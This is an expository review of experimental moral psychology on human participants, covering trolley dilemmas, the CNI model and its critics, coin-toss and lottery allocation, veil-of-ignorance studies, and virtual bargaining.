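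The model also helps explain why people judge the two main trolley cases differently. Among 702 Polish participants, C predicted approval of the switch better than approval of the push, while N predicted disapproval of the push better than disapproval of the switch. A preference for inaction predicted disapproval of the push but not of the switch. The same norm, as the model measures it, seems to matter more when the killing is done by pushing someone.

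In the model, people asked what they would do differ in two ways from people asked what is acceptable. Across several studies, they were less sensitive to norms (r = −0.15) and had a stronger preference for inaction (r = 0.22). In a trolley case, the first difference makes people more willing to sacrifice someone and the second makes them less willing. The effects can offset each other, so a study that uses only trolley cases can miss both.

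Psychopathic traits correlate with much lower N (r = −0.45) and slightly lower C and I. People with these traits therefore accept more sacrifices mainly because they respond less to norms against harm. If anything, they also respond less to the greater good than other people.

The results are less clear for people who say they hold utilitarian beliefs. A questionnaire by Guy Kahane and colleagues separately measures willingness to harm some people to help more, and impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Neither attitude reliably predicted C. People who were more willing to harm had much lower N (r = −0.44), and people with more impartial concern had a slightly weaker preference for inaction (r = −0.14). Gawronski and Ng take the last result to show that impartial concern does affect answers to dilemmas, contrary to Kahane's criticism of trolley research. But impartial concern ought above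 all to make people respond to the greater good, which C measures, so the lack of a reliable link with C still supports Kahane's doubts about how much these answers reveal.

### Does reflection favour outcomes?

When Gawronski and Ng pooled the available studies, reflection was associated with slightly higher values of both C (r = 0.08) and N (r = 0.12). Under the simple form of the dual-process theory, reflection should raise C without changing N. Results varied between studies. Time pressure lowered C in a German study, but a distracting task in two American studies increased only the preference for inaction.

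These studies mostly varied how much people could think, whereas Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, varied what people thought about. They ran three experiments, with 165 American online workers, 249 American students and 503 British online workers. Everyone judged whether the act was acceptable in 48 dilemmas (12 scenarios in four versions each). Some participants had to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and knew they would have to explain some of them later. Others had to trust their gut reactions. The third experiment added a group who had to take a moment to think about their gut reactions.

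Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments, from 0.40 to 0.49 in the first, from 0.56 to 0.62 in the second, and from 0.61 to 0.67 in the third. In the third experiment, people who thought about their gut reactions had an N of 0.59, so pausing to think was not enough to raise N. C rose only in the second experiment, from 0.29 to 0.32. In the combined data, C was 0.26 whether or not people thought about reasons. After Ng and colleagues excluded a few unusually slow or fast participants, the groups took about the same time to answer.

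In the combined data, people's answers changed only slightly when they had to think of reasons. Participants who didn't have to do so accepted an average of 4.93 of the 12 beneficial acts that a norm forbade, and those who did accepted 4.71. For harmful acts that a norm forbade, the averages were 1.83 and 1.60. Those who thought of reasons accepted slightly more of the acts that a norm required, 10.15 instead of 9.93 when the act was beneficial and 6.96 instead of 6.70 when it was harmful. Each change is about a quarter of one dilemma, but all four are toward following the norm. A standard set of trolley-like dilemmas includes only beneficial acts that a norm forbids, and an analysis of those answers alone found no significant effect.

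Ng and colleagues' finding is hard to reconcile with the view that deontological answers come only from quick emotion. It also counts against the claim that people merely invent reasons for judgments they have already made, since the instruction to find reasons changed the judgments. But Ng and colleagues didn't record what participants thought. Participants may have reasoned about duties, or they may have looked for answers they could comfortably defend to someone else. The second explanation is plausible because earlier research found that people view those who follow norms more favourably than those who maximize outcomes.

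This result does not necessarily contradict Patil and colleagues' finding that reasoning went with concern for outcomes and not with concern for norms. They compared people who differ in reasoning ability and style, while Ng and colleagues gave similar people different instructions. Someone who is good at puzzles may be quicker to notice that an act saves more lives, but may still give more weight to norms when she has to justify herself. The two teams also used different measures, and D includes some of what the CNI model assigns to inaction. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning can support giving more weight to either outcomes or norms, depending on its content.

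### Is a preference for inaction a moral principle?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, criticize the CNI model for treating inaction as separate from deontology. Many deontologists hold that killing is worse than letting die, and the medical maxim "first, do no harm" is a rule against causing harm by acting. Someone who applied this maxim consistently to dilemmas in which every option does some harm would show a general preference for inaction. The model would count that preference as a mere tendency, even though it came from one of her moral principles.

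Baron and Goodwin illustrate the point with vaccination. In an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Baron, many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would cause half as many deaths as the disease it prevented. If these people were simply reluctant to act, they would still be choosing more deaths over fewer. Their reluctance would explain why they were not utilitarians, but it would not show that they really were utilitarians who only appeared otherwise.

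Gawronski and Ng accept that both N and I could count as deontological. They keep the two parameters separate because the same influence can affect each one differently, as the comparison between judging and choosing shows. In a later response, Baron and Goodwin accept that a researcher could reasonably reserve the word "deontology" for moral concerns. People prefer harmful inaction to harmful action even in decisions that affect only themselves, which suggests that the preference is not always moral. A good test would be to check whether the same people prefer inaction in both moral and non-moral choices, but Baron and Goodwin know of no study that has done this.

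### Do participants accept the premises?

A more damaging objection is that participants may not see the norms and consequences that the researchers meant to put into the stories. To reverse the roles of acting and not acting, some of the dilemmas have the participant block another person's act. In one version of the transplant dilemma, a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, and in the reversed version she could stop a colleague from doing so. Baron and Goodwin argue that the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm that requires stopping someone else from doing so. If so, people may act less often in the reversed version because the norm is weaker, and this may wrongly appear in the model as a preference for inaction.

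Blocking a colleague also has consequences, since he may retaliate and overruling him may weaken the hospital's chain of command. His decision may also be evidence that he knows something the participant doesn't. In a dilemma about a kidnapped journalist, the researchers assume that a norm requires paying the ransom to save him, although the kidnappers will use the money to buy weapons and kill more people. A participant who thinks nobody should ever pay kidnappers would refuse out of respect for a norm, but the model would attribute her refusal to something other than respect for a norm.

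Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defended the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. They argued that a C or N above zero shows that changing the consequences or the norm changed people's answers in the expected direction, which can happen even if participants never consciously think about the norm. They also presented more data to show that the model fits across different scenarios as well as different people. Baron and Goodwin's (2021) rejoinder, also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, describes much of this defence.

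Baron and Goodwin grant that the model fits well and that the new data address much of their worry about inconsistency between scenarios. But they point out that a model that fits well can still have the wrong parameter values. They also think the tests of whether a dilemma works are too weak. A dilemma passes if most participants read it as the researchers do, but a minority who read it differently can still change the results.

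Baron and Goodwin's main concern is "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences, such as killing the student to prevent an outbreak of stomach cramps. Estimating all three of the model's parameters requires a fair number of these answers. They think most of them come from people who interpret the story in an unexpected way. If people with psychopathic traits do this more often, the model's estimates could make them look less sensitive to norms when they have only understood the story differently.

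To show what happens without perverse answers, Baron and Goodwin describe a health provider that can afford one of two cancer tests. The old test would go to all its members and save 1,000 lives. The new one would go to a random half and save 1,100. A norm of equal treatment would require the old test, even though it saves fewer lives. Other versions swap the numbers of lives or change which test the provider already planned to use. If half the participants always follow the norm and the other half always choose the option that saves more lives, nobody gives a perverse answer. The model then estimates C as 0.5 and N as 1, but it can't estimate I, because no answers reach the last step of the tree. In Baron and Goodwin's experiment with dilemmas of this kind, perverse answers largely disappeared.

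The same example shows why researchers should not compare C and N directly. The participants are evenly divided, yet N is twice as large as C, because N applies only when consequences have not already determined the response. If the tree put norms first, N would be 0.5 and C would be 1. Ng and colleagues note that the two orders fit the data equally well, so the fit can't show which is right. A change in N is more informative than its size. Baron and Goodwin accept that the order has not changed the conclusions of most studies so far.

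Perverse answers are common enough to take the objection seriously. Among Ng and colleagues' participants who didn't have to think of reasons, about 15% of answers accepted a harmful act that a norm forbade, and about 17% rejected a beneficial act that a norm required. Still, misreading doesn't easily explain the effect of thinking about reasons. If reasons had only helped people to understand the stories as intended, perverse answers should have become rarer and C should have risen along with N. But answers also moved towards the norm in the dilemmas where norm and consequences conflict. When Ng and colleagues repeated the analysis without five scenarios that critics might reject, the effect was much smaller, but N still rose. The direction of the finding therefore looks more reliable than its size.

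### Neither method measures fair procedure

Process dissociation estimates how much people's answers reflect outcomes and how much they reflect norms, and the CNI model adds a general preference for inaction. Neither has a parameter for reasoning about fair procedures, so both count any such reasoning as something else.

A participant might accept a harm only if the people affected would have agreed to it before they knew who would suffer. Like the campers in the flooding valley, those people would have agreed to save the larger number, so this participant will choose the option that saves more lives in all four versions of a CNI dilemma. Her C will be 1, the same as that of someone who only counts lives, and process dissociation will also give her a U of 1.

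A real procedure can distort the results even more. Imagine that the person from the earlier example, with C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5, reads dilemmas in which everyone affected has voted for the act. Half the time she follows the vote and acts, and otherwise she decides as before. Her rates of inaction in the four versions fall by half, to 0.26, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.24. The model then calculates a C of 0.10, an N of about 0.13 and an I of about 0.18. She appears to care less about consequences and norms and to favor acting, although the only change is that she follows the vote half the time. The model would fit her responses perfectly, so the analysis would not reveal the mistake.

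A researcher could detect her respect for the vote by presenting the same dilemmas with and without one and giving the vote its own parameter, much as some later models add agreement as a third factor.

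## Fair procedures for deciding who bears a harm

In 1841, people in an overcrowded lifeboat threw others overboard to keep it afloat, and one of those involved later stood trial. Keren and Teigen (2010) recount in *Decisions by coin toss* that the judge condemned him because nobody had drawn lots, not because he had failed to prevent the killings. The judge was objecting to how the victims were chosen, since drawing lots might have cost just as many lives.

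A procedure can matter apart from its result for several reasons. If everyone in the boat draws lots, each person has an equal chance of surviving, and nobody has ranked the losers below the winners. Lots are also impartial, whereas a sailor who picks the victims himself may spare his friends. Someone who agreed to the draw beforehand also has less ground for complaint if she loses. If the passengers have a voice in the decision, one of them may point out something the sailors missed. Even if the decision stays the same, the sailors have had to justify it to the people they are about to harm.

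A procedure can have some of these features and lack others. The sailors could draw lots among passengers who never agreed to a lottery. A vote would give everyone a voice, but forty passengers could vote to throw out the one they dislike.

A fair method is also different from a fair distribution of harm. If two people draw lots for a painful task, the method is fair even though one of them ends up with all the pain. If an official instead splits the task equally between them, the pain is distributed fairly, but neither had a say in the decision.

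### Should the numbers count?

Drawing lots is easiest to defend when the same number of people will die whatever the result. In his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek defended tossing a coin even when one option would save more people. In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others each need only a fifth of it. Taurek said that if he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of surviving.

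Taurek's main argument is that nobody suffers the loss of five lives. Each of the six people stands to lose only their own life, and that loss is as terrible for the one as for any of the five. In his view, someone who saves the five because their combined loss is greater treats people like valuable objects in a fire, where it makes sense to rescue as much value as possible.

T. M. Scanlon, building on work by Frances Kamm, gave an influential reply that doesn't rely on adding up losses. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Bob. Their claims balance, so she may toss a coin. Now suppose Carol is next to Bob, and the rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. If she still tosses a coin, she does what she would have done if Carol weren't there, and Carol can complain that her life made no difference to the decision. To give Carol's claim any weight, the rescuer should let it break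 the tie and save Bob and Carol.

A defender of Taurek can answer that the coin does give Carol an even chance of survival. A compromise is for the rescuer to draw one name from everyone at risk and save that person, along with anybody who can be saved at the same time. In Taurek's case, each of the five would have a five in six chance of surviving, and the one would have a one in six chance. This lottery gives weight to every person's presence, but one time in six, five people die so that one can be saved.

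Few ordinary people seem to agree with Taurek. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, Arora, Savulescu and colleagues (2016) surveyed online workers, most of them American, about whom to rescue from drowning. Of the 90 who answered, 88 chose to save five people over one, and the other two chose to toss a coin.

Respondents to the same survey also had to decide which of two critically ill newborns should get the only free intensive care bed. They could choose either baby or toss a coin. When one baby had a 20% chance of survival and the other had 10%, about three quarters chose the baby with the better chance. When the chances were 51% and 49%, only 53% of respondents did. When one baby would live for 41 years and the other for 40, two thirds tossed a coin. Most respondents therefore seem to have looked at outcomes first and used chance to settle near-ties. Some may also have doubted that a doctor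 could predict a lifespan to within a year.

### Tossing a coin for a life

Some people refuse to toss a coin even when they can't find a better reason for choosing one person over another. Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments on this, mostly with students in the Netherlands. In the first, 119 students read about a car crash involving a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man. Both will die without intensive care, and the hospital has only one free place. One doctor favours the woman because the man caused the crash, another favours the man because he has longer to live, and a third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

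Some of the students judged the arguments. The others read that the third doctor recommended a coin toss, and chose between the woman, the man and the coin. Most of the first group thought the arguments were equally strong, but few of the second group chose the coin. Keren and Teigen repeated the comparison with other students and other decisions:

| Decision | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
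|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intensive care place | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets a donated kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The differences for the article and the evening out were small enough to be due to chance, so the reluctance to use a coin seems specific to grave decisions. It persisted when death was less certain. In another version of the crash story, the hospital had two places, one offering an 80% chance of survival and the other 40%. Only 29% of students chose the coin, about the same as the 31% in a comparison group with a single place.

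Students who judged the arguments equal but rejected the coin flip were not necessarily inconsistent. If the arguments balance, a doctor can pick either patient without going against the arguments. Still, strikingly few students wanted to give both patients a chance.

Keren and Teigen's subtitle describes coin tosses as "inappropriate but fair", but their participants thought the coin was fair only in a limited sense. When students had to choose the fairest option in the crash story, 36% chose the coin. Others rated the fairness of tossing a coin for the two patients at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate group compared four ways of choosing a patient that Keren and Teigen counted as random, and 39% ranked the coin as the fairest, ahead of letting a nurse decide (26%), picking a room number (19%) and drawing a name (16%). People can think a coin is the fairest lottery and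 still think a lottery is an unfair way to decide who lives.

The wording of the third option in the crash story strongly affected how many students chose it. When the option was to "toss a coin", 30% chose it, compared with 67% when it was to use "a random device" and 78% when it was to give both patients "an equal chance". Keren and Teigen conclude that people approve of equal chances in principle but dislike the practice. That is probably part of the explanation, but some students may have taken "an equal chance" to mean that the doctors should try equally hard to save both patients.

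Keren and Teigen say that tossing a coin satisfies "distributional fairness", because it distributes chances equally, but not "procedural fairness", because people expect someone to decide for a reason. Both ideas concern how the decision is made, not how much harm each person ends up with. In an unpublished experiment they describe, a doctor can't decide between two treatments for a single cancer patient, so he tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked this, which suggests that the lack of a reason bothers people even when nobody could be treated unequally.

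People accept a coin toss more readily when they can see that there is no reason to prefer either person. Keren and Teigen replaced the crash victims with two middle-aged women and gave no reason for preferring either. Students who read only this story rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.0 out of 10 on average, no higher than in the original story. Students who had just rated the original story gave it 5.5. This may help to explain why so many of Arora and colleagues' respondents chose to toss a coin between babies who would live for 40 or 41 years. They answered 20 questions, many with much larger differences between the babies, so they could see how little one year mattered by comparison.

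### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The best-known imagined procedure is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people don't know their own place in society and so can't choose principles that favour themselves. (Imagined negotiation is different, because the people bargaining usually know their positions.)

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, that applied this idea to particular dilemmas. In the footbridge experiment, some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people in danger. They then said what they would want for themselves, knowing that a push would raise their chance of living from one in six to five in six. When they later judged the ordinary footbridge case, they approved of the push more often than participants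 who had read only that case.

Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about driverless cars, and a choice between giving real money to a more or a less effective charity. The charity experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to judgments about hypothetical deaths, although choosing a charity is very different from killing someone.

The exercise requires people to think about numbers, probabilities and other people's perspectives, and any of these could have changed their answers. To test this, researchers gave 735 people a story about a car that could either kill nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian and a one in ten chance of being the passenger, so they were equally likely to be any of the ten people. For the other group, the odds were reversed. Both groups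 had to think about probabilities, but only the first was thinking impartially, and it was more willing to have the car save the nine.

This comparison alone can't show whether equal odds made people more inclined to save the nine or reversed odds made them less inclined. But the footbridge experiment had a comparison group that did no exercise, and the effect went in the same direction, so impartial thinking is the most plausible explanation.

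#### The last ventilator

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, tested this reasoning against a real procedure, the queue. During a peak of the pandemic, they gave Americans a story in which a 65-year-old arrives at a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and staff are already preparing the older patient for the last ventilator. Whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants judged whether the doctor could give it to the younger patient instead, some after imagining they had an equal chance of being either patient.

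In the first study, with 414 participants, 66% of those who had done the exercise approved of giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. In a repeat with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61% and 53%. The exercise changed the answers of older participants most:

| Age of participant | No exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
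| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Only 110 participants were 60 or over, so the size of the change in that group is uncertain. These figures also exclude people who failed a comprehension test on the story, and more people failed in the group that did the exercise. When Huang and colleagues included everyone, approval among the oldest participants still rose from 33% to 55%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the veil removed a self-serving bias. The results fit that conclusion, but older people may also respect queues more, and an exercise that steers everyone towards one answer could hide a difference in values as well as one in self-interest. The study also doesn't show what people think of a lottery for ventilators, because the only alternative to saving more years of life was to follow the queue.

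#### A procedure that favours the better outcome

When people behind the veil have equal odds of being anyone affected, they reach the same answers as they would by counting lives, as happened with the campers in the flooding valley, even though the veil looks like procedure-based reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of veil to defend a form of utilitarianism.

In Rawls's own version, the people behind the veil don't know the odds of ending up in any position. As Le Pargneux explains, Rawls thought they would use the *maximin* principle, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't settle the footbridge case, because the worst outcome is death whether or not the bystander pushes.

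In the ventilator case, the two versions lead to the same choice. If the younger patient gets the ventilator, the worst outcome for someone behind the veil is dying at 65, and the best is gaining 55 years. If the older patient gets it, the worst is dying at 25, and the best is gaining 15 years. Someone who cares only about her own lifespan should therefore want the younger patient to get it, whatever her attitude to risk. But 23% of participants in the larger study didn't want this. Some of them may have kept thinking about the queue, although they were instructed to consider only their own interests.

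In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. Participants' choices behind the veil offer little support by themselves, since anyone with equal odds of being each person affected would favour saving more lives out of self-interest. Their later judgments of the ordinary dilemmas are more informative, because they were no longer told to think about their own survival. But those who approved of the push may have thought it was justified because everyone would have chosen it in ignorance, or the exercise may have made them more impartial and they then counted lives.

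The experiments can't distinguish these reasons. A test could help if it used a case like Thomson's surgeon, in which the healthy man refuses to be cut up even though he would have agreed behind the veil. People who approve of a harm only because of the imagined choice would have to decide whether his actual refusal overrides it, while people who only count lives would ignore both. Until someone runs such a test, the results are better evidence that impartiality makes people favour better outcomes than that people treat an imagined agreement as a justification.

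Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that if the veil is effective and robust, the fact that most people make a judgment behind it can be evidence for that judgment. Arora and colleagues' survey gives some reason to question the veil's robustness. They repeated two of their questions and asked respondents to imagine that one of the babies would be their own, without knowing which. With this veil, 89% preferred the baby with the better prognosis on one question, compared with 93% without it, and 77% did on the other, compared with 80%, so the veil made no detectable difference. But there was little room for an increase, and the same people answered both versions, so they may have wanted to be consistent.

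### Protecting the person who would suffer most

When a harm can be spread among several people, maximin and minimising total harm can favour different choices. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, studied this with 68 participants at a university in Seoul. The harm was a cold-pressor test, a painful exposure to very cold water. Participants first underwent 20 seconds of it themselves, then made 150 choices about whether one person or a group of three or four people should undergo it, for 30 to 180 seconds each.

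For example, participants might choose between 120 seconds of pain for one person and 60 seconds for each of three people. The first option causes less pain in total (120 seconds instead of 180), but under the second, no one suffers for more than 60 seconds. The researchers told participants that one of their choices might be carried out on real people. This was a cover story, but most found it convincing, with an average belief of 4.0 out of 5.

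On average, participants protected the single person in 59% of their choices, assigning about 68 seconds more pain overall to do so. Sometimes one of the options would happen automatically unless the participant pressed a button. Participants didn't generally prefer to leave this default alone, as they might have if they mainly wanted to avoid actively harming anyone. They were more likely to protect the single person when the default did so.

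Zoh and colleagues then modelled the choices. Let *O* be the seconds of pain for the one person, *G* the seconds for each member of the group, and *N* the size of the group. The advantage of harming the one person is:

V = (1 − α)(NG − O) − α(O − G + φ)

The first part is the total pain that this choice avoids, and the second is how much more pain the one person would bear than a group member would. The weight α runs from 0, for someone who considers only the total, to 1, for someone who considers only the worst-off person. The parameter φ adjusts how much extra pain for one person is acceptable. A participant is more likely to harm the one person when V is positive and more likely to harm the group when it is negative.

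The average values were about 0.95 for α and −10 for φ. With these values, V is −44.5 in the example above, so the model predicts that the participant will protect the single person. If that person would suffer for 70 seconds instead of 120, V is 5.5 and the model predicts the opposite. People tolerated small differences and their choices were somewhat inconsistent, so an α of 0.95 doesn't mean that they protected the single person 95% of the time.

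Zoh and colleagues call φ "agreeability" and interpret it as a person's idea of what everyone could reasonably accept. Adding φ improved the model, and its value varied widely between participants without a clear link to α. But the researchers didn't ask participants what the people affected would agree to. Mathematically, φ is a constant preference for one side or the other, and many things could produce such a preference.

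The researchers scanned participants' brains during the task and analysed 52 of the scans. Activity increased with the extra pain the single person would bear in several regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, which is often active when people think about other people's minds. Participants with a higher α responded more strongly to this extra pain in regions including the insula, and less strongly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in valuing options. Participants with similar values of φ also responded more similarly in the caudate and the cingulate gyrus.

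These differences suggest that α and φ reflect separate processes. They don't confirm that φ is about agreement, because all of these regions contribute to many kinds of thinking. Zoh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set the sample size in advance, that larger studies should repeat the work, and that people in other cultures may choose differently.

This study is about how fairly harm is distributed, not how fairly the decision is made. The participant decided alone, and the people who would supposedly feel the pain had no vote, no lottery and no chance to object. Rawls derived maximin, the principle of protecting the worst-off person, from an imagined procedure, but someone can protect that person out of sympathy without imagining any procedure. Zoh and colleagues could make the method fairer by drawing lots to decide who faces the cold water alone, but the pain would be just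 as unequal.

The findings don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whatever happens, so protecting the worst-off person gives no reason to refuse the push. In the cold-water task, however, people could make the worst outcome milder by spreading the pain.

### When the method makes a harm easier to accept

The clearest evidence that people value an impartial method comes from Keren and Teigen's last experiment. They asked 81 people to rate how acceptable it would be to give a kidney to one patient, give it to the other, or toss a coin. The coin toss averaged 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient and 5.5 when one patient was a distant relative of the doctor. In the second case, people were about as willing to accept the coin toss as the doctor's choice. People seem to value a coin toss mainly because it prevents a decision made for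 a bad reason, such as favoring a relative.

People also accept a coin flip more when reasoning has visibly failed. In an experiment with 314 students, 23% of those who had to choose in the crash story used the coin. The share rose to 48% when the two doctors were each adamant, and to 40% when a third doctor asked whether anyone could think of a better method.

For decisions that affect a whole community, people may prefer a method that gives them a voice. Keren and Teigen cite a large Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste. Only 26% of respondents found a lottery acceptable, while more accepted negotiation, the existing process of parliamentary approval, or a decision by foreign experts. But these methods differ in other ways too. Negotiators can offer compensation and experts may find a safer site, so we can't tell from the survey how much people valued having a voice. The survey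 also concerned a risk to a community rather than a certain death.

There is therefore little direct evidence on whether people accept a harm because of the method used to decide who bears it. Keren and Teigen's participants mostly evaluated methods before anyone knew who would lose, and Huang and colleagues' participants judged what a doctor or bystander should do. In a more direct test, every participant would read that the same patient died for lack of a ventilator, and only the way of deciding who got it would vary. In the first version, the doctor would choose between two patients. In the second, a lottery would decide without the patients being asked, and in the third, both patients would agree to the lottery beforehand. If people found the death more acceptable in the second version than in the first, the equal chance would explain it, and any further increase in acceptability in the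 third would be due to consent.

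## Imagining what the people affected would agree to

Sometimes nobody can ask the people affected for their consent, because they are away, unconscious or too numerous. Someone who has to decide anyway can use virtual bargaining and act on the deal these people would have agreed to.

The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater first used the idea to explain how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players must each pick A or B. If both pick A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both pick B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Once both have picked the same option, neither can gain by switching alone, so standard game theory allows either pair of choices. But both players can see that the first would never agree to B, so both pick A.

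Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) propose in *When rules are over-ruled* that people sometimes think breaking a rule is acceptable if everyone affected would agree to it. Nearly all the evidence concerns damaged property, small sums of money or minor inconvenience, not injury or death.

### How an imagined bargain works

Suppose a stranger offers Hank $10,000 to damage his neighbour's property. Repairs would cost $1,000, and Hank can't reach his neighbour before he has to answer. Someone who uses virtual bargaining to judge what Hank may do goes through four steps:

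1. *Identify who is affected.* Here it is Hank and his neighbour.
2. *Estimate what each would gain or lose compared with having no deal.* If Hank pays the neighbour *p* dollars, Hank gains 10,000 − *p* and the neighbour gains *p* − 1,000.
3. *Ask whether a deal exists.* Any payment between $1,000 and $10,000 leaves both of them better off, so it does.
4. *Permit or forbid the act.* Hank may do the damage if he pays his neighbour enough. If repairs cost $12,000, the stranger's money wouldn't cover them, so Hank would have to refuse.

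Many payments would leave both men better off. One standard way to choose among them is to multiply the two men's gains together and take the payment with the largest product. This product is called the *Nash bargaining measure*.

| Payment to neighbour | Hank's gain | Neighbour's gain | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 | 0 |
| $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | 8,000,000 |
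| $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 | 20,000,000 |
| $5,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 | 20,250,000 |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | 8,000,000 |

The product is highest at a payment of $5,500, where the two men gain equally. A payment of $1,000 only compensates the neighbour, leaving him no better off than if the stranger had never come, so the product is zero. The sum is the same in every row, so someone who only adds up the money has no reason to prefer one payment to another.

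This calculation is only an illustration. Levine and colleagues did not fit a Nash product to their data, and people presumably don't multiply gains in their heads. Le Pargneux distinguishes "fully-fledged" virtual bargaining, in which someone imagines the offers and counter-offers, from a "minimal" kind, in which someone goes straight to an arrangement that benefits both sides, such as an even split. He thinks fully-fledged virtual bargaining is probably rare.

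The illustration also assumes that the neighbour only cares about the repair bill. He might want much more than $1,000 if his grandfather had carved the mailbox. The bargain depends on the price he would accept, so the researchers had to measure that price separately.

### A blue house and a million dollars

In 2018, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, gave 151 online participants three versions of a story about Hank. In the main version, a rich stranger offers him $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on holiday, and the stranger wants an answer that day. Participants chose the most morally acceptable response from four options:

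- accept and give the neighbour some of the money, which fits contractualism
- accept and give the money to charity, which fits consequentialism
- refuse, which fits deontology
- accept and keep everything, which the researchers expected all three theories to disfavour.

The most popular answer was that Hank should give the neighbour some of the money. Many who chose it wanted him to hand over half, and many others suggested $5,000, which might cover repainting. In the second version, the stranger wants Hank to paint his own house. Participants tended to say that Hank could keep the money, and very few thought he should give his neighbour any.

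In the third version, somebody else paints the neighbour's house blue by mistake, and a stranger gives Hank $1 million with no strings attached. Participants were about as likely as in the main version to say that Hank should give his neighbour money, although there was no deal for the neighbour to agree to. So the wish to see the neighbour paid could come from sympathy alone. The size of the payments is better evidence for virtual bargaining, because a neighbour can ask for a share of the profit only if Hank needs the neighbour's agreement. In the third version, where he doesn't need it, most participants suggested only enough to repaint the house, and almost nobody suggested an even split.

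The researchers also asked 24 people to explain in their own words what Hank should do. About three quarters said he should accept, and many brought up paying the neighbour without prompting. 43% mentioned property rights, and nobody mentioned charity. When participants imagined being the neighbour, 96% said they would accept half the money.

Yet only 43% thought there was an ethical way for Hank to accept. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". The participant may have been using "ethical" to mean "within the rules", as Levine and colleagues suggest. Some participants may instead have thought accepting was wrong, and were giving advice about what would be sensible. The experiment had only 24 participants, and its later questions told them to imagine a conversation with the neighbour, so it is better evidence that some people reason this way than of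 how many do.

### Changing the offer and the damage

Study 1 of the 2024 paper tested the idea with numbers. Each of 360 online participants read about one offer to Hank: $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million, or a threat to kill his son if he refused. They then judged whether he could do each of ten things to his neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. They also said how much Hank would owe his neighbour if he went ahead. Another 100 people stated the lowest price at which they would let the stranger do each of these things to their own property. (An experiment in the 2018 paper has the same design and the same numbers of participants, so it probably isn't independent evidence.)

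Levine and colleagues compared virtual bargaining with several rival explanations. In one of them, the "preference-based" model, Hank cares about his neighbour's welfare, but less than his own.

| Explanation | What should affect acceptability | What Hank should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule against touching others' property | Neither damage nor offer | No specific prediction |
| Lenient rule against damaging property | Damage only | No specific prediction |
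| Simple outcome-counting | Damage and offer | Any amount |
| Outcome-counting in which money matters less to richer people | Damage and offer | Half the offer |
| Hank's concern for his neighbour | Damage and offer | Compensation for the damage |
| Virtual bargaining | Damage and offer | Compensation or half the offer |

The last two explanations also predict that Hank should hand over the whole offer if it doesn't cover the damage.

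Acceptability rose with the offer and fell with the damage. Both effects were statistically clear, so neither version of the property rule can explain the overall pattern. But the other four explanations all predict it.

The payments help separate these four. Across all the offers and all kinds of damage, many participants thought Hank should pay half. Many also thought he should hand over everything, mainly when the offer was too small to cover the damage. Levine and colleagues then set aside the even splits. The remaining payments closely tracked the prices that the other 100 people had demanded when the offer was $10,000 or more, but not when it was $100 or $1,000, which rarely covered those prices.

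Only virtual bargaining predicts both the even splits and the payments that tracked the damage. Outcome-counting explains only the first, and concern for the neighbour explains only the second. However, Study 1 can't rule out that some participants counted outcomes while others cared about the neighbour.

The payments also have a simpler explanation. Participants had to assume that Hank had accepted the offer, and the analysis included those who thought he was wrong to accept it. They could believe that Hank owed compensation for the wrong, and that he shouldn't keep all the profit, without believing that the payment made the act acceptable.

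The even splits also don't show exactly which deal people had in mind, because the researchers counted any payment between 50% and 55% of the offer as an even split. In the worked example, this range includes both $5,000, which divides the offer equally, and $5,500, which divides the gains equally.

#### The fitted model

The model that Levine and colleagues fitted in 2018 doesn't calculate a payment at all. It gives the probability that someone will find the act acceptable:

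Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × compensation)))

Here *compensation* is the price the neighbour would probably demand, β adjusts that price for extra trouble such as a damaged friendship, and γ determines how sharply the probability changes. The probability is 50% when the offer equals β times the compensation, and it rises as the offer increases.

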